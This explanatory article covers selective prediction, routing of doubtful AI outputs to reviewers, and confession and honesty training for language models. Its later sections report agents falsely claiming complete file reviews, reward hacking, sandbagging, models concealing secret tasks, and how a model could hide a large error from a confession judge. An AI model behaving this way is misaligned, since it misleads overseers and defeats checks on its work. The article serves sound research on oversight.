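# Selective Prediction and Human Verification as a Complement to AI Models' Own Error Reports

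## How selective prediction and routing work

Selective prediction uses a rule to estimate whether a machine-learning model's output is likely enough to be right, and withholds the outputs that fall short. Routing means sending a withheld output to a stronger model or a person for checking. The idea of selective prediction dates to 1950s work on machines that read printed characters. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

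A trained model returns an answer for every input. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that this includes inputs quite unlike the training data, and that a wrong answer can have serious consequences in medical diagnosis or engineering. If a person checked every answer, the model would save little work. Selective prediction is a compromise that lets most answers go out unchecked and has a person check those most likely to be wrong.

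Selective prediction can be used alongside another safeguard, the self-report, which is a model's own statement that its output is wrong, incomplete or contrary to instructions. OpenAI's version, called a confession, is a separate output that the model produces on request after its answer.

### From answer to checked answer

The process starts with a model's answer, which might be a single digit or a page of prose. Someone must be able to judge, at least in principle, whether the answer is right. This is easy for a digit, but an image caption requires a convention because many different sentences can describe the same picture. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured each caption's similarity to a reference caption and used a cut-off to decide which captions were correct.

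Next, the system gives the answer a score, called a routing signal, which it uses to rank outputs from most to least likely to be right. The score can come from many sources. Garris and Wilson (1992) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, used the strength of a neural network's highest output when it read hand-printed characters on forms. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, had a language model state its confidence as a number alongside its answer. Sarkar and colleagues used a separate model to compare the caption with the image, because the first model had no fixed list of possible captions to which it could assign probabilities.

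For routing, the order of the scores matters more than their size. Luo and colleagues stress this, contrary to the common assumption that good calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right) automatically gives good selective prediction. Suppose a model gives every right answer a score of 0.6 and every wrong answer a score of 0.5. The scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

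The system accepts an answer when its score *s* is at least the threshold *τ*, and routes it when *s* is lower. The scores of right and wrong answers overlap, so some right answers fall below any useful threshold and some wrong ones sit above it. Garris and Wilson trained a second neural network on all the outputs of the first to decide which readings to reject. They expected it to outperform a simple threshold, but it did not. They explained that the first network had already discarded nearly all the useful information apart from the winning score, so an effective second network would need information that had not passed through the first.

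Finally, a checker confirms or corrects the answer. In the Institute's system, the checker was a person at a keyboard who could use the surrounding context to type in the right character or mark it illegible. The arrangement is called deferral when the checker is a person and a cascade when it is a more expensive model. No checker is perfect, and Garris and Wilson note that even people cannot read some handwriting.

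### Counting the errors that remain

Say the model gives *N* answers, the system accepts *A* of them without checking, and *W* of the accepted answers are wrong. Then:

- coverage = *A* / *N*, and the review rate is 1 − coverage
- selective risk = *W* / *A*
- escaped errors = *W*, which equals selective risk × coverage × *N*
- undetected errors = escaped errors + errors the checker missed + errors the checker introduced

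*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines two standard measures, coverage and selective risk, for any model *f* paired with a selection function *g*, which equals 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one. Coverage is the average value of *g* over all inputs the system might receive, Φ = E[*g*(*X*)]. Selective risk is the average loss on accepted inputs, R = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / Φ, where *Y* is the true answer and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody knows the full distribution of future inputs, so the counts above only estimate these two quantities from a sample.

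Averaging selective risk across batches can also give the wrong overall figure when the batches have different numbers of accepted answers. If one batch has 9 errors in 900 accepted answers and another has 20 in 100, their risks are 1% and 20%, which average to 10.5%. The combined risk is 29 errors in 1,000 accepted answers, or 2.9%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore pools results by dividing total errors by total accepted answers.

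Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 100 of them are wrong. The 200 lowest-scoring answers fall below the threshold and go to a human reviewer, and 70 of those are wrong. The other 800 go out unchecked, with 30 errors. Coverage is 80% and the review rate is 20%. Selective risk is 30/800, or 3.75%, compared with 10% if all 1,000 answers had gone out unchecked.

The reviewer corrects 56 of the 70 wrong answers, lets the other 14 stand, and changes 2 right answers to wrong ones. This leaves 30 + 14 + 2 = 46 undetected errors.

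Most of this improvement comes from using the signal to choose which 200 answers to review. If the 200 were picked at random, about 20 would be wrong. The same reviewer, who fixes 80% of wrong answers and spoils about 1.5% of right ones, would correct 16, miss 4 and spoil about 3. With the 80 errors in the unchecked answers, that leaves about 87. Random selection therefore removes 13 errors, compared with 54 when the reviewer uses the signal. The table shows other cases with the same reviewer.

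| What the reviewer checks | Escaped | Missed | Introduced | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 answers at random | 80 | 4 | about 3 | about 87 |
| The 200 lowest-scoring answers | 30 | 14 | 2 | 46 |
| All 1,000 answers | 0 | 20 | about 14 | about 34 |
| 200 answers picked by a perfect signal | 0 | 20 | about 2 | about 22 |

Checking every answer takes five times as much work as checking the 200 selected by the signal, and removes only 12 more errors. A perfect signal would leave fewer errors than full review, because the reviewer would have fewer correct answers to change by mistake. These figures assume that the reviewer performs equally well on every set of answers, which real reviewers may not.

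After review, the routed answers still contain 16 errors in 200, or 8%, which is more than double the rate among the answers nobody checked. The reviewer received the difficult cases, so the higher rate does not mean the review was poor. But a low selective risk does not guarantee a low error rate across the whole output. Here the final error rate is 4.6%, somewhat higher than the selective risk.

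A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the signal is informative, lowers selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the risk–coverage curve, which researchers often summarize by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Luo and colleagues compute the AURC on a finite test set by ranking the answers from most to least confident, taking the selective risk of the top answer, then of the top two, and so on to the end, and averaging the results. With five answers of which one is wrong, the AURC is 0.04 if the wrong answer ranks last and about 0.46 if it ranks first, although accuracy is the same in both cases.

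A lower AURC can also come from a model that makes fewer mistakes. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 audit by Gu and Hopkins that proposed further measures to separate the quality of a model's confidence scores from its accuracy. A comparison between two systems also means little if one answers far fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares its methods at matched coverage, adjusting the threshold of one until it answers as many questions as the other.

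### Refusals, filters and full review

Selective prediction withholds answers that are too likely to be wrong. A chatbot that refuses a request also withholds an answer, but it does so on the ground that the request should not be fulfilled, even if the answer might have been correct.

A filter for harmful content works more like selective prediction, since it may also compute a score and compare it with a threshold, but its score measures harm. It would therefore pass a harmless but incorrect calculation of someone's tax bill, which is the kind of output routing is meant to catch.

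Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish designs that screen the input before the model answers from designs that examine the model's output. Screening the input takes little compute and can flag a case unlike anything in the training data, but it cannot catch a wrong answer to an ordinary question because it happens before the model answers. The scheme described here scores answers, so it may catch both kinds of failure.

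Having a human review every case is selective prediction with coverage set to zero. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* reports that US regulators had cleared only a handful of medical machine-learning tools for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings, and expected clinicians to oversee every use of the others. It proposes a middle course in which the algorithm gives guidance on easy cases and refers difficult ones to a human expert.

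### From reading machines to language models

The earliest of the standard references is Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which deals with characters corrupted by worn print or noise in the reading device. Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision in which the machine may decline to name the character, a possibility that became known as the reject option. He gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The resulting rule rejects a character whenever the best guess is not probable enough, given those weights. He also considered fixing the share of characters the machine may reject and making as few errors as possible on the rest. In 1970 he published a paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

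For decades afterwards, El-Yaniv and Wiener complain, most researchers added a reject option to particular learning methods without establishing how good the trade-off could get. They set out to map this trade-off in their paper. A system can trivially avoid errors by rejecting every input. Strictly, its selective risk is then zero divided by zero, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* calls undefined. It is harder to establish whether a system can guarantee zero errors and still answer some inputs.

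El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a selective system can guarantee no errors on the inputs it accepts, but only under strong conditions. The data must contain no noise, and the correct rule must belong to a known, finite set of candidates. The system then accepts an input only when every candidate that fits the training data gives the same answer. The correct rule is among those candidates, so a unanimous answer must be right. With infinitely many candidates, the general guarantee fails. Even with simple linear classifiers, for some distributions of inputs, any system that is certain to make no errors must reject everything. Very low risk may therefore require much lower coverage, and a language model answering open-ended questions is far from meeting the conditions for the guarantee.

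Later work was more practical. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* added a reject option to already trained networks. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the system rejects enough inputs to stay within that rate with high probability. In 2021, Xin and colleagues compared confidence scores for language tasks. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes current systems in the older terms, with the language model as the predictor and the decision to abstain as the reject option.

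Luo and colleagues train the language model itself for selective prediction. Their method rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, giving more weight to answers in which the model has high confidence, because those are the ones that pass a strict threshold. They note that ordinary training on answers a program can verify often leaves models overconfident.

Most of this research measures what happens to accepted answers and includes little about rejected ones. That made sense for a theory of classifiers, but in real operations the reviewer's mistakes matter too. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in businesses, models the outcome of human review and evaluates the reliability of the person and the machine together. The definition of undetected errors given above also considers both together.

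A self-report may not be enough, because it can include only the mistakes the model has detected, and a model that has misinterpreted a question may well mark its own answer as correct when checking it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) scored answers from the small model Qwen-7B either by their average probability or by having the model check them. At 80% coverage, switching from average probability to self-checking cut the error rate from 37% to 27% on a set of science questions, but only from 44% to 40% on questions that play on common misconceptions.

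## What models' reports of their own errors catch and miss

How much a self-report can reveal about an error depends on what information the model has about it. Suppose someone asks a model to add up fifty receipts in several currencies. If it skips ten of them and presents the total as complete, that is a known breach, because its record of the task shows the omission. If it finds two exchange rates for the same day and picks one, it has a doubt. If it misreads a 1 as a 7, it has made an unnoticed mistake. Training a model to be honest can lead it to report the known breach, and asking it to list its uncertainties can lead it to report the doubt. Neither will reveal the misread digit unless the model rereads the receipt and gets the digit right.

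Researchers can't look up what a model knows, so they have to infer it. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. One sign of such a belief is that the model answers correctly once the pressure to lie is gone. Under this definition, a slip that the model would recognise on a second look also counts as a lie, so the line between known breaches and unnoticed mistakes is less sharp than it appears from the receipts.

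### What agents put in their final reports

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader, and normally ends with a message about what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared these messages with the agents' logs. The researchers asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe what the review covered. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model.

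In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the unopened files in 213, and disclosed them in only 152. This means 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, and the rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

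The evidence of the unopened files was in the model's context every time, but the model may not have kept track of it, so some of these cases may be unnoticed mistakes. The rates also come from only five review tasks, which Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Still, newer models clearly have the problem too. The GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, even though they came out after OpenAI had trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

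How a model is asked to report its work greatly affects how often it claims unsupported success. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. With ordinary instructions, the models claimed unsupported success in 22.8% of responses. Telling them not to claim anything they had not observed reduced this to 9.3%. When they had to fill in a form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, the rate fell to 0.8% overall and from 34% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5.

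Much of the original 22.8% came from prompts that pressed for a false answer. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false reports of success reached 85% when the user insisted on a choice between fixed options, and was close to zero when the request was neutral. Every tool in the test had failed, so the experiment cannot show whether the form would lead a model to deny a real success. But the models evidently had the information they needed to report the failure, and a form was enough to get them to report it.

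### How confession training works

OpenAI trains the model to fill in the form. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The request for a confession comes in a system message, which is an instruction from the operator and not the user. The confession has three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
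- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls

The analysis is for known breaches and the list of uncertainties is for doubts, so an unnoticed mistake would appear in neither.

During training, a separate judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and the score affects only the reward for the confession. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets a second reward for admitting it. The judge can score a confession without establishing whether the answer broke a rule, so OpenAI can apply the method to tasks for which nobody has the correct answer.

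Models learn to exploit weak judges of their answers, which is known as reward hacking, and they could do the same with judges of their confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of faking a solution well enough to pass the tests, so faking is more likely to be rewarded. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, the model does better to confess as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and the judge has to check only that line.

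One experiment trained a model with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter from a chef in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternate. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, and the judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, which are its reports of its own violations, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. In the chef example, the confession lists the word counts as a goal the answer failed to meet.

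### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It is easy to read this as meaning that the model confessed to 95.6% of its breaches. In fact it is the probability that the model breaks an instruction *and* then does not confess, so the denominator is all answers, including those that broke no rule. The share of breaches that go unreported is

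P(no confession | breach) = P(breach and no confession) / P(breach)

and it depends on how often the model misbehaves. If 20% of answers break the rules, 4.4% means that 22% of breaches go unreported. The table shows how much the result changes with other invented rates.

| Answers that break the rules | Breaches per 1,000 answers | Breaches not confessed | Share of breaches not confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
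| 5% | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 20% | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| 50% | 500 | 44 | 8.8% |

The tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so breaches were presumably common in them, and the true share is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Breaches should be rarer in everyday use, but the 4.4% would change too, so it is a poor guide to how many breaches a confession would catch there.

OpenAI also examined the confessions that failed. Almost all failed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake, rather than because it was deliberately concealing one. This is what one would expect if a model can report only the mistakes it has noticed. Barak and colleagues add that intentional misbehaviour should be the easiest kind to confess, because the model already has the evidence.

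In a follow-up with a somewhat improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues sorted confessions by how clearly they described the misbehaviour. When the model had behaved well, training changed little. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to state that it had failed a specific goal. The untrained model had more often said it was unsure. Results got worse in one test, on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the reason.

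### More honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and a co-author of the Wang paper, doubts that confession training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and nothing in the training tasks obviously encouraged the model to lie in a confession, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. Marks suspects that the model became more thorough instead, which is still useful.

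Gabriel Wu of OpenAI replied that his team had examined the model's failed confessions from before training and found no deliberate omissions there either, which partly supports Marks. Wu did rule out the explanation that the model had merely learned to satisfy its training judge, because the judge in the tests had different instructions and asked only whether the confession described one particular kind of misbehaviour. He granted that any judge might give longer confessions more credit, and that false confessions rose slightly in some tests. He thinks Marks may be right, but that honesty may also have improved. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, agreed that blatant lies in confessions were rare from the start. He finds the trained confessions better and more precise, and wants to train at a larger scale before drawing conclusions.

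Wu's best counterexample is the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to cheat and to admit it at the same time. But the experiment had no comparison run without confession training. OpenAI's researchers expect that confessions would not have improved without it. Marks thinks they might have, because he has not seen models become more secretive about reward hacking as they learn to do it.

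Testing honesty requires a model that would otherwise lie when asked, so Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 a secret task alongside its official one and told it to keep the secret task confidential. One such task was to book only American Airlines flights, even when these cost far more. When they questioned the model afterwards, it always denied having a secret. They then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully stated whether the answer was right. The trained model admitted to nearly all its secret tasks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets found with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 1. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

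Some of this may be disobedience. The training also reduced how often the model followed the operator's instructions when the user contradicted them, from 72% to 61%, and secrecy was one of those instructions. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

In a variation on the training, they taught the model only to admit errors already present in the text, without training it to make those errors. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the questioning recovered no details on any. Marks concludes that such training works only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. He puts the remaining effect near zero, slightly lower than the published figures show.

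Li and colleagues also used difficult exam questions that the model got wrong every time, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed the answer. Training the model to correctly call these answers false removed most of the gain in honesty, while training it to call them true restored much of the gain. Honesty training therefore seems to work by matching the model's reports to its beliefs. In this experiment, teaching the model to admit mistakes it could not recognize did not make it honest about anything else.

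Wang and colleagues covered a wider range of lies. In two of their five settings, an ordinary Claude model lied under pressure, for instance by giving a wrong answer to a user who planned to steal a neighbour's WiFi password. The other three settings used models trained to lie or hide something, such as a coded instruction that the model obeyed but denied knowing about. On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Training on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt asking for honesty raised it to 65%.

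They also tried to train a separate honest-only mode, much like OpenAI's confession channel. This worked no better than training the models to be more honest in general, and the models still sometimes lied in that mode. Barak believes OpenAI's results challenge this finding, but agrees that the question needs more work.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had more success with a separate reviewer. The reviewer is a small set of extra weights that are switched on only after the model has answered, so training them cannot affect the answers. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and never to admit doing so. When simply asked to review its answers, this model admitted nothing. The added reviewer flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary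 copy of the underlying model, which had not been trained on the invented flaws, flagged 46.1% of the affected answers, so the reviewer seems to have used knowledge that an outsider could not get from the text. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts, so the exact figures may not hold up.

All these experiments assume that the model knows it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that, for many models trained to lie, nobody has verified that they believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to give wrong answers may produce them by reflex, or may have come to believe them. Wang and colleagues had this problem with a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When the conversation continued, the model conceded an error 77% of the time when its solution was wrong, but also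 40% of the time when its solution was right. Some of the apparent gain in honesty could be a gain in accuracy or a greater readiness to apologise.

### Why a clean report is hard to check

The case for confessions relies on admissions being easy to verify. But to verify a model's claim that its answer has no errors, a judge has to check the whole answer, which is as hard as checking it without a confession. A model could then learn to report small errors and omit a large one.

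Suppose a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding the model's explanation of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model would then lose its reward fifty times as often by confessing as by staying silent, so training would favour silence.

Barak replies that staying silent is the better strategy only if the model can predict almost perfectly what the judge will miss. A less certain model is safer confessing, since the judge is unlikely to reject an admission that comes with evidence. OpenAI is also exploring judges that get more computing time than the model they assess, and a heavy penalty for leaving any tampering or judgement call out of the confession. This is plausible for crude cheating of the word-count kind, but less convincing for subtle faults in work that is hard to evaluate, because a penalty works only when the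 judge finds the omission.

Better lie detectors would help with such cases, but progress has been modest. Wang and colleagues asked the lying models, in a separate conversation, to judge whether their own statements were false. Given one lie and one honest statement, a model rated the lie as more likely to be false about 82% of the time, and the best honesty training and prompting raised this to 88%. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on models' lies. On kinds of lie that weren't in their training data, these detectors barely beat models that had only been given instructions, and larger models given instructions often did better.

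Even a perfect lie detector would miss a mistake that the model had not detected, because the model's report would not be a lie. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed form of a confession leaves another gap, since a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still omit a problem that none of them covers. Incentives to confess do not help with the misread receipt either. The model would report the total as correct, and the judge could find the error only by reading the receipt.

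## Signals that an output may be wrong

A model that misreads a 1 as a 7 on a receipt will not report the mistake, but it may have given the 7 a probability of only 60% and the 1 a probability of 35%. A routing signal can use these probabilities to flag the possible error. If the model gave the 7 a probability of 99%, only a different kind of signal could catch the mistake.

The main signals differ in what they cost and in how much access to the model they need.

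| Signal | Extra work per answer | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Access to the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | Nothing |
| Agreement among samples | Several more answers, often 3 to 15 | A way to tell whether two answers mean the same |
| Re-checking by the same model | One short extra pass | Access to the probabilities |
| Trained error predictor | Almost none | The model's internal activity, and answers marked right or wrong |
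| Confidence tokens | One more token | A model the operator can retrain, and answers marked right or wrong |

Researchers often compare signals by their AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

### How the signals work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers have low probabilities even when every token was likely, so many systems average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.71 per token.

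*Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 exam questions. The probability of the chosen answer averaged 0.554 when the model was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. These averages are clearly different, but they don't show how many wrong answers had a high probability, and a check based on probability would miss those answers.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering. The reasoning has largely settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so a high probability may show only that the answer matches the reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. The study fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability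 raised the predicted correctness with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. The larger model showed no such reversal. The reversal doesn't prove that the probability would mislead if used alone, because the formula combined it with other signals, but it is a good reason to retest the signal whenever the reasoning setting changes.

Stated confidence is simpler, since the model writes a number next to its answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are imprecise because the models made only 17 errors between them. The number also depends on how one asks for it. Equivalent requests about the same answer changed it by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

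Agreement requires asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and comparing the answers. Semantic entropy is a refined version that groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Ten answers that split by meaning into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80, while ten that all mean the same have an entropy of zero. This signal takes the most computation of any in the table because it requires ten extra answers and comparisons between them. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) also tested a substitute that takes less computation, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the entropy would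 be high.

It is unclear whether the extra answers are worth the compute. In Meyer's test, agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of only 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other, well below the AUROC of stated confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the opposite for a model that runs on users' own devices. Checking that model's answers against five samples beat the best low-compute signal by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on mathematical word problems. An operator therefore has to compare signals on its own model and task rather than rely on a published ranking.

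To re-check an answer, the system shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that, for Qwen-7B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, re-checking did better than average token probability but worse than summed probability. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 27.1% with re-checking and 23.5% with summed probability, which needs no second pass.

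Re-checking was still better than summed probability at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.753. Summed probability presumably left fewer errors because it started with better answers. The study also used it to choose among the multiple-choice options, but applied re-checking to options chosen using average probability. At 50% coverage, where the error rate depends more on ranking, re-checking had the lower error rate, at 12.1% against 14.8%.

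On TruthfulQA, which uses common misconceptions as wrong options, summed probability had an error rate of 25.7% at 50% coverage, against 35.1% for re-checking. To keep errors to 20%, a system using re-checking could accept 0.9% of answers, while one using summed probability could accept 35.1%. A model that shares a misconception will probably confirm it when asked again. TinyLlama, the smallest model tested, had an AUROC of 0.363 on these questions, so it usually rated its wrong answers above its right ones. All five models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may check themselves better.

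A trained error predictor, or probe, is a small classifier that learns from answers already marked right or wrong. Its input is the model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took this activity from the end of the answer. Phillips and colleagues took it from the question alone, so their probe learns which questions the model tends to get wrong but cannot respond to a mistake in a particular answer.

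*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-REF, a method that builds the error predictor into the model by training it to mark its answers with confidence tokens. The researchers had a small model answer the training questions, added a "confident" marker to each right answer and an "unconfident" marker to each wrong one, and trained the model on the results. They left the text of the wrong answers out of the training signal, so the model learned to mark such answers without becoming more likely to give them. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" marker divided by the combined probability of both markers.

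With Self-REF's confidence markers, a system could send 39% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from Llama3-8B to the larger Llama3-70B and match the accuracy of sending them all. Using token probabilities from a fine-tuned Llama3-8B required sending 90%, and using stated confidence required sending 100%, partly because the stated numbers tend to cluster around a few values. When Chuang and colleagues trained the markers on a different set of questions, the share rose from 39% to 70%. This nearly doubles the number of questions the larger model has to answer, though they call the loss slight. The markers can also be wrong. In a processor problem, the model gave the minimum number of clock cycles as seven and marked the answer as confident, but the correct answer was six.

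The length of an answer is easy to measure, so any other signal should at least outperform it. Althoubi found that shorter answers were much more likely to be right on a set of competition mathematics problems, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. For one model, the AUROC from counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" fell from 0.81 to 0.47 once he removed the effect of length. Length is of little use on trivia, where most answers are short, and its AUROC there was 0.51 for the on-device model.

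### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right and states a confidence of 80% every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to send to a reviewer, because any threshold would either accept them all or reject them all. A reviewer with time for 200 answers would have to pick them at random and would find about 40 of the 200 errors.

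Conversely, a model can be badly calibrated but still route answers perfectly, as in the earlier example where every right answer scores 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. The useless model has an ECE of zero, while the perfect router has an ECE of 0.42 if it also gets 80% of its answers right. Real signals are less extreme, but signals with similar ECEs can still differ in how useful they are for routing. On medical exam questions, Self-REF and fine-tuned token probabilities had almost the same ECE, 0.066 and 0.059, but to match the larger model, Self-REF had to send it 40% of the questions, while the token probabilities had to send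 it 80%.

Developers often correct an overconfident model by rescaling its scores, for example by turning every 0.9 into 0.7 and every 0.8 into 0.6. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out that a rescaling that keeps the scores in order cannot improve selective prediction, because the system accepts the same answers as before at any coverage. Rescaling is still worth doing if someone will read the score as a probability.

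### Training a model to rank its answers

Since calibration and ranking differ, Luo and colleagues trained models directly on the area under the risk–coverage curve. To see how, list *N* answers from most to least confident, and let *e*ⱼ be 1 if the answer in place *j* is wrong and 0 if it is right. In these terms, the AURC is

AURC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*i*) (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ᵢ)

An error in place *j* counts towards the error rate of the top *j* answers, the top *j* + 1, and every larger group up to *N*. Collecting these contributions gives each place a weight:

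AURC = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *e*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = 1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*N*

With five answers, the weights are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20, so an error in the most confident answer raises the AURC more than eleven times as much as an error in the least confident. Dividing the first and last weights by five gives the AURCs of 0.46 and 0.04 in the earlier example.

The AURC has a drawback as a training target, because right answers contribute nothing to it. A model would get no more credit for a right answer it was sure of than for a lucky guess. Luo and colleagues therefore count each right answer as −1 instead of 0. The weights always add up to *N*, so this turns the AURC into 2 × AURC − 1, which is lowest for the same rankings. Reversing the sign gives the reward in their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR):

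reward = +*w*ⱼ for a right answer, −*w*ⱼ for a wrong one

An answer's rank depends on all the other answers, and ranking the whole dataset at every training step would be too slow. Luo and colleagues instead take 48 questions at a time, have the model answer each 32 times, and rank the 1,536 answers together.

They compared RLSR with two other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) also subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0, so a wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

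| Training | AURC, HotPotQA | AURC, six other datasets | Accuracy of the most confident 10%, HotPotQA | ECE, HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.44 | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.47 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.46 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

RLCR had by far the best calibration, and RLSR had the best ranking. On the other datasets, training with either RLVR or RLCR made the ranking worse than it was before training. When the training data was mathematics instead, RLSR had a smaller lead in ranking, with an AURC of 0.24 against 0.26 for RLCR and 0.28 for RLVR.

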